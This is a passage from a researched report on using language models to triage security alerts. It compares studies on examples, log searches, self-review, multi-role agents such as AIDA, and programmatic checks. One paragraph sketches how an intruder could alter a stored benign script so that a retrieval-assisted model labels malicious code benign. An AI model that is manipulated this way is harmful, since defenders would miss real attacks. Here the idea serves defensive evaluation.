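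Research in other fields supports the concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output and discount contrary information, in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a rate measured among doctors would be a poor estimate of the rate in a SOC.

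Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model. The researchers would vary whether the model gives reasons, sources or a confidence figure. To measure how often analysts accept wrong answers, the experiment would need alerts with known labels and some deliberately wrong verdicts. The wrong verdicts should include real attacks labelled benign, because the university study could not show whether its analysts would catch that error.

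## Experiments that add evidence or checking

Researchers have run the same model on the same cases with and without some kind of help to find out what reduces errors. Worked examples and log searches raised scores considerably, but asking a model to review its own verdict often lowered them. Most of these tests cover few kinds of attack. In the largest one, flagging every alert from two detection rules would have scored slightly higher than the best system.

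### Worked examples and similar scripts

Splunk continued its PowerShell test with Llama 3 8B on a sample of 1,000 scripts, half of them malicious. It first repeated the one-word prompt, then added three malicious and three benign scripts with labels, about as many as the model's input limit allowed. These verdicts were still closed-book. Next, Splunk put labelled scripts in a database, and a program added to the prompt the two or four that most resembled the script being judged. Finally, Splunk fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small, older language model that sorts text into categories and can't write answers.

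| Method | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate | Time per script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word prompt | 78% | 100% | 28% | 0.74 seconds |
| Six fixed examples | 86% | 99% | 16% | 0.74 seconds |
| Two most similar scripts | 97% | 89% | 3% | 2.5 seconds |
| Four most similar scripts | 96% | 89% | 4% | 6.3 seconds |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 99% | 98% | 1% | 7.7 microseconds |

(The false positive rates come from the formula for balanced samples given earlier.)

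Six examples cut the false positive rate from about 28% to 16% without slowing the model. The model got better at recognizing harmless scripts, much as the models in AuditBench did after the researchers rewrote the prompts. Splunk describes the gain as better identification of malicious scripts, but recall fell slightly.

Adding similar scripts lowered the false positive rate much further, but the model then missed 11% of the malicious scripts. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 10 real attacks, the model would leave about 160 false alarms with the six fixed examples and miss almost no attacks. With the two most similar scripts, it would leave about 27 and miss one attack on average. The fixed examples are therefore the better choice for a team that considers one missed attack worse than about 130 false alarms.

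Splunk doesn't explain how it kept the database separate from the test scripts. Malicious scripts often come in families of near-copies, so the model may sometimes have needed only to repeat the label of a similar script in the database. The same doubt applies to RoBERTa's training data.

A company could use such a database to supply the local knowledge that a closed-book model lacks, for example by storing its own inventory script with the label "benign". But if an intruder added a few lines to that script, the most similar entry would be the harmless original, and the model might then label the altered script benign too.

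### Fixed log searches

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (April 2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov compared verdicts with and without log searches. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour periods on a web server, taken from a public collection of simulated logs. In one period, an attacker probed the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in, while the other had no attack.

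In the simple version, the model received the alert and a summary from Suricata, a program that checks network traffic for known attack patterns. The summary gave the number of events and alerts, the most frequent types of alert, and the busiest addresses. The full workflow began with the same material and then had four steps:

1. The model chose up to four prepared searches, could write one of its own, and had to pick keywords for a text search of the login and system logs.
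2. A program ran the searches within fixed limits.
3. The model summarized the results.
4. The model answered "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or asked for one more round.

The researchers ran each version 100 times per model and period. Each cell gives the number of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

| Model | Attack, summary only | Attack, workflow | No attack, summary only | No attack, workflow |
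|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

No model ever recognized the attack from the summary alone, but with the workflow they recognized it in 93% of runs on average. The paper's text attributes the summary-only failures to wrong "benign" verdicts, but its table shows "uncertain" in 264 of the 400 runs. "Uncertain" is the right answer for a model that has seen little more than event counts, so the 0% score mixes bad guesses, mostly from Gemma, with justified abstentions.

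GPT-5-mini still answered "uncertain" for the harmless period even with the workflow, although it requested a second round in 98 of the 100 runs. It never confused the two periods, but an analyst would still have had to review every false alarm.

All the runs concern the same attack, so the 93% shows how consistently the models recognized that attack and isn't a detection rate in the usual sense. The most telling evidence was a series of 286 failed logins for a single user, and the first step's instructions told the model to look for repeated login failures. An attack that the instructions didn't describe might have been much harder to find.

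The models in the simple version weren't given the failed logins, because those were in the login records, which the summary didn't cover. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* nevertheless describes both versions as having the same data and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. Pasting the search results into a single prompt would show how much the steps add beyond the evidence, but Eilertsen and colleagues didn't try this.

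### Five ways of investigating an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much larger test, ALERT-BENCH, built by replaying four days of logs from a simulated company network through Wazuh. The test uses 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack. A model receives one alert, can search the surrounding logs and alerts, and then either dismisses the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

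The researchers gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the same alerts and search tools in five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Procedure | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 | 0.74 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 | 0.62 |
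| Self-Refine | An investigation, then self-criticism and a revised verdict | 115 | 65 | 0.55 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions and a revised verdict | 158 | 69 | 0.37 |

(Most of the counts are calculated from the published rates.)

Direct-Prompt was the simplest of the five arrangements and performed best, but it still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2%.

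Tsegai and colleagues then read the records of all 6,235 investigations for explanations. They found that the model tended to dismiss an alert when its searches came back empty. By their figures, ReAct dismissed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which it found no records, and 47 of the 155 for which at least one search returned something. An empty result means only that one search matched nothing, possibly because the model chose the wrong time window or search term. After the failed lookup in Bruneau's test, Gemma 4 made the opposite mistake and named malware types without evidence.

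However, empty searches can't account for most of the errors. Of the 602 missed attack alerts across the five arrangements, 211 followed an investigation that found no records. In the other 391, the model found records and still dismissed the alert. Alerts with little related activity may also be harder to judge, so the model might have missed some of the 211 anyway.

Self-review did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 16 wrong verdicts and 79 right ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and spoiled 132. Self-Refine mostly turned correct dismissals into false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification caught 54 fewer attack alerts than it had originally and added about as many false alarms. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new record and was only reinterpreting what it had. Self-review had mixed effects in HIDBench, and Hahn still found frequent mistakes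 after five verification passes.

The model also ran about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, although a wrong dismissal is more dangerous because nobody may look at the alert again. In four of the five arrangements, it had found fewer records before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating. This is partly the problem with empty searches again, since a model that dismisses alerts after finding nothing will have found less before its dismissals.

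The five arrangements often missed different alerts, and 199 of the 225 were caught by at least one. Anand and colleagues suggested combining models because they saw a similarly small overlap in errors. But a team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would also pass on 143 harmless alerts. Its F1 score would be 0.70, lower than Direct-Prompt's alone.

### AIDA's separate roles

To address these failures, Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA, which divides an investigation among four components. Three are separate calls to a language model with different instructions. One of their examples, a harmless alert about a successful login to a mail server, shows how the components work together.

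The Strategist chooses the searches. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs them and records whether each one returned data, matched nothing or failed. In the example, the searches turned up seven logins by the same user within three minutes, all from one address inside the company. The Strategist then had to give a verdict and cite its evidence. It proposed "attack" with a confidence of 0.95, on the grounds that the logins were too close together for a person to have made them.

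The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the reasoning behind it. It checks whether the facts cited are in the record and looks for contradictions or missing evidence. Here it objected that there were no failed logins and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or requests another round, with a maximum of three rounds. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation is thorough enough. It correctly dismissed this alert.

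On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.958. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other arrangements. A perfect system would have sent 18.0%, the share that belonged to the attack. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 24,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $2,600 a day.

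The researchers also removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack:

| Roles | Attack alerts caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, who decides | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system caught no more attack alerts than the Strategist alone and raised four fewer false alarms, but it used more than five times as much text. The difference in F1 between the two versions could be due to chance. Only removing the Judge from the full system had a statistically clear effect.

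The main test supports the same conclusion. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, each time correctly changing "attack" to "harmless", so it never caught an attack alert that the Strategist had missed. No investigation went to a second round. The fall in missed attack alerts from 91 to 7 therefore came from the Strategist's own verdicts, before any debate.

The most likely reason for the gain is the Strategist's instructions. It is told that missing an attack is much worse than raising a false alarm, that an empty search isn't evidence of harmlessness, and that when an attacker scans a system for weaknesses, the alert's own text is often the only sign. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from such scanning, and Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. The Strategist could also make more searches than Direct-Prompt.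 Tsegai and colleagues report no run in which Direct-Prompt received the same instructions, so it's unclear how much of the gain required a new design and how much could have come from adding a few sentences to the prompt.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal. On the 300 alerts, AIDA scored 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, the same as with GPT-4.1. With four other open models, some of them far larger, it scored between 0.098 and 0.777. Extra rounds helped one model, GPT-OSS 120B, which corrected seven verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 verdicts but changed 33 from right to wrong.

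### A rule that scores higher

The list of alerts in ALERT-BENCH raises a more serious doubt about AIDA's result. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two of Wazuh's detection rules. One fires when a web server answers a request with an error, and the other fires when the same visitor gets repeated errors. The attacker caused these errors by trying long lists of web addresses to see which existed. None of the harmless alerts in the sample came from either rule.

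A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed all the others would catch 220 attack alerts with no false alarms:

F1 = 2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 5 missed + 0 false alarms) ≈ 0.99

That is higher than AIDA's 0.958, and the program would need neither a model nor log searches. The comparison favours the program, because it relies on knowing the labels in advance. The program would also fail on a real network, where broken links and outdated bookmarks cause web errors all day. But the comparison shows that a system can score extremely well on this test without weighing any context, so AIDA's score is weak evidence that it investigates well.

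The other five attack alerts are more informative, although there are few of them. Three came from a scan for network services and two from the attacker's use of `sudo`, the Linux command for running programs with administrator rights. AIDA caught one of the five, and the published counts imply that Direct-Prompt also caught one, so AIDA's whole advantage over Direct-Prompt comes from catching more web-scan alerts. An analyst who had received some of the 133 web-scan alerts that Direct-Prompt escalated would already have known about the scanning. Missing 40% of the attack alerts is therefore a much less serious failure than missing 40% of the attacks.

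Because so many alerts are nearly identical, the statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper gives tiny probabilities that AIDA's lead is due to chance, but the calculation treats each alert as an independent case. If a model tends to dismiss web errors, that one tendency can determine the result in 187 cases. The same problem affects the three failures. They may be common in other settings, but ALERT-BENCH mostly shows how GPT-4.1 handled web scans.

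Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second simulated network with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is better evidence, but with a sample of only 20, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The paper does not report how the other arrangements performed on this network or which rules produced the attack alerts. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with its verdict because they had only the same incomplete evidence.

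*CORTEX* (2025) offers some further support for dividing the work. It compares a single agent with a group of specialized agents that use tools, and reports that the group had a higher F1 score for alerts needing action (0.78, up from 0.66) and fewer false positives by the paper's measure (14.2%, down from 24.9%). That gain is much smaller than AIDA's.

### Checks that need no model

An ordinary program can catch some mistakes with less computation than a second model. The simplest check searches the input for each reported indicator. It rejects most invented indicators, but also rejects real ones that the attacker has hidden. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, two thirds of the real indicators are hidden in some way.

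A better check also searches decoded versions of the input. Kim and colleagues graded their indicators with a decoder that could produce these versions, since it never runs the script and can apply its rules up to four times in a row. With this decoder, the search would find about half of the real indicators.

The effect on a real model can be estimated from its recall at each level. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered about 1,610 correct indicators. A plain text search would confirm 49% of them, and a search that includes decoded text would confirm about 73%. The other 27% would fail the check even though they are correct, so a team should have an analyst review unconfirmed indicators rather than delete them automatically.

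Passing the check doesn't make an indicator correct either. Kim and colleagues' categories of false indicators show what would get through:

| False indicator | Example | Result of a text search |
|---|---|---|
| Sample copied from the prompt | `cdn.example.test` | Caught |
| Invented domain | `downprofits.ru` | Caught |
| Malformed address | `htps:/a.co` for `https://a.co` | Caught, though easy to repair |
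| Domain with its beginning cut off | `sports.ca` for `24sports.ca` | Passes, unless the program requires whole names |
| Address that is too general | `a.b.com/x` for `a.b.com/x/y` | Passes |
| Harmless service named in the script | `ifconfig.me/ip` | Passes |
| Other harmless text | `fileserver` | Passes |

The check therefore helps most with weaker models, which often copy from the prompt. Kim and colleagues didn't test the decoder as a filter, so its effect on precision is unknown.

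Conventional extraction tools, which look for text shaped like a web address or file path, can't replace the model. The best of the three in the benchmark had an overall F1 score of only 0.22. On the recent PowerShell scripts, however, Microsoft's free tool MSTICPy scored 0.44, level with the small Qwen3 8B and somewhat below GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.57. PowerShell scripts are the samples most like command lines, so such a tool is worth trying first if a team only wants the visible addresses in a command.

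Programs can check citations in written reports in a similar way. In one example from *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026), a model received a list of evidence about a sample of the password stealer AgentTesla and wrote a report of 16 statements. Fifteen cited an item on the list, and none cited an item that didn't exist. This kind of check can detect invented sources but not misreadings of real ones, such as the university assistant's mistake about a password stealer.

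Checks can also apply to what happens after a verdict. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial company. A program then compared the plans with written rules about which actions need approval. It removed 466 actions that broke the rules, without removing any steps that human analysts had included in their own plans. Putting the same rules in the prompt was less dependable because it made one provider's plans more compliant and the other's less so. The program can't determine whether an incident was real, so it would pass a properly approved plan to take a healthy server offline.

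Canale recommends sending any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst, so the model cannot dismiss it. This protects only against mistakes on alerts that already look dangerous. An attack that resembles the nightly inventory run would get a low score and still go to the model.

### Looking up hashes, signatures and reputations

No published study seems to have compared a model's verdicts on commands with and without a lookup of the file's hash, signature or reputation. This is surprising because analysts do such lookups every day and the malware procedure in *LEGION* includes them.

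The closest trial tested indicators that models extracted from articles about attacks. *CyberThreat-Eval* compares four OpenAI models, two of them fine-tuned, with and without a system that checks their output against sources such as VirusTotal. Checking raised precision from 82.4% to 85.0% for GPT-4o, from 69.4% to 74.7% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, and by 2 to 4 percentage points for the other two. The paper's text gives a gain of 26 points, which contradicts its table. The decimal point may be misplaced, since GPT-4o gained 2.6 points.

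Some of this modest gain may come from the analyst feedback that the system also added to its prompts, rather than from the lookups. GPT-4o took about four times as long with the system, and recall fell. Recall would be expected to fall if the system discards indicators that aren't in VirusTotal, since new malicious files and domains often aren't there either.

The choice of samples can make a lookup seem far more useful than it is. In *From Sandbox to Enforcement*, 34 of 48 matches with outside sources were file hashes. The paper notes that these matches were almost guaranteed because the samples came from MalwareBazaar, a public malware database. A trial that took its malicious files from such a database would mostly measure whether the database lists files that came from it.

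Living off the land creates the opposite problem, because a hash lookup gives the same clean result whether an intruder or an administrator runs PowerShell. The result should therefore leave the verdict unchanged. A model that treated it as evidence of safety would miss more attacks with the lookup than without it.

A useful trial would therefore take commands from both ordinary machines and real intrusions, and have the model judge each one several times, with more records each time. The model might first see the command alone, then also the parent process, then the signature and hash of any script, and finally the deployment log. Some lookups should fail or return nothing, because ALERT-BENCH suggests that models handle those cases badly. The trial should also include pairs in which an intruder and an administrator run the same command and only one record differs. The model is using the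 evidence if its verdict changes when that record changes but not when an irrelevant one does.
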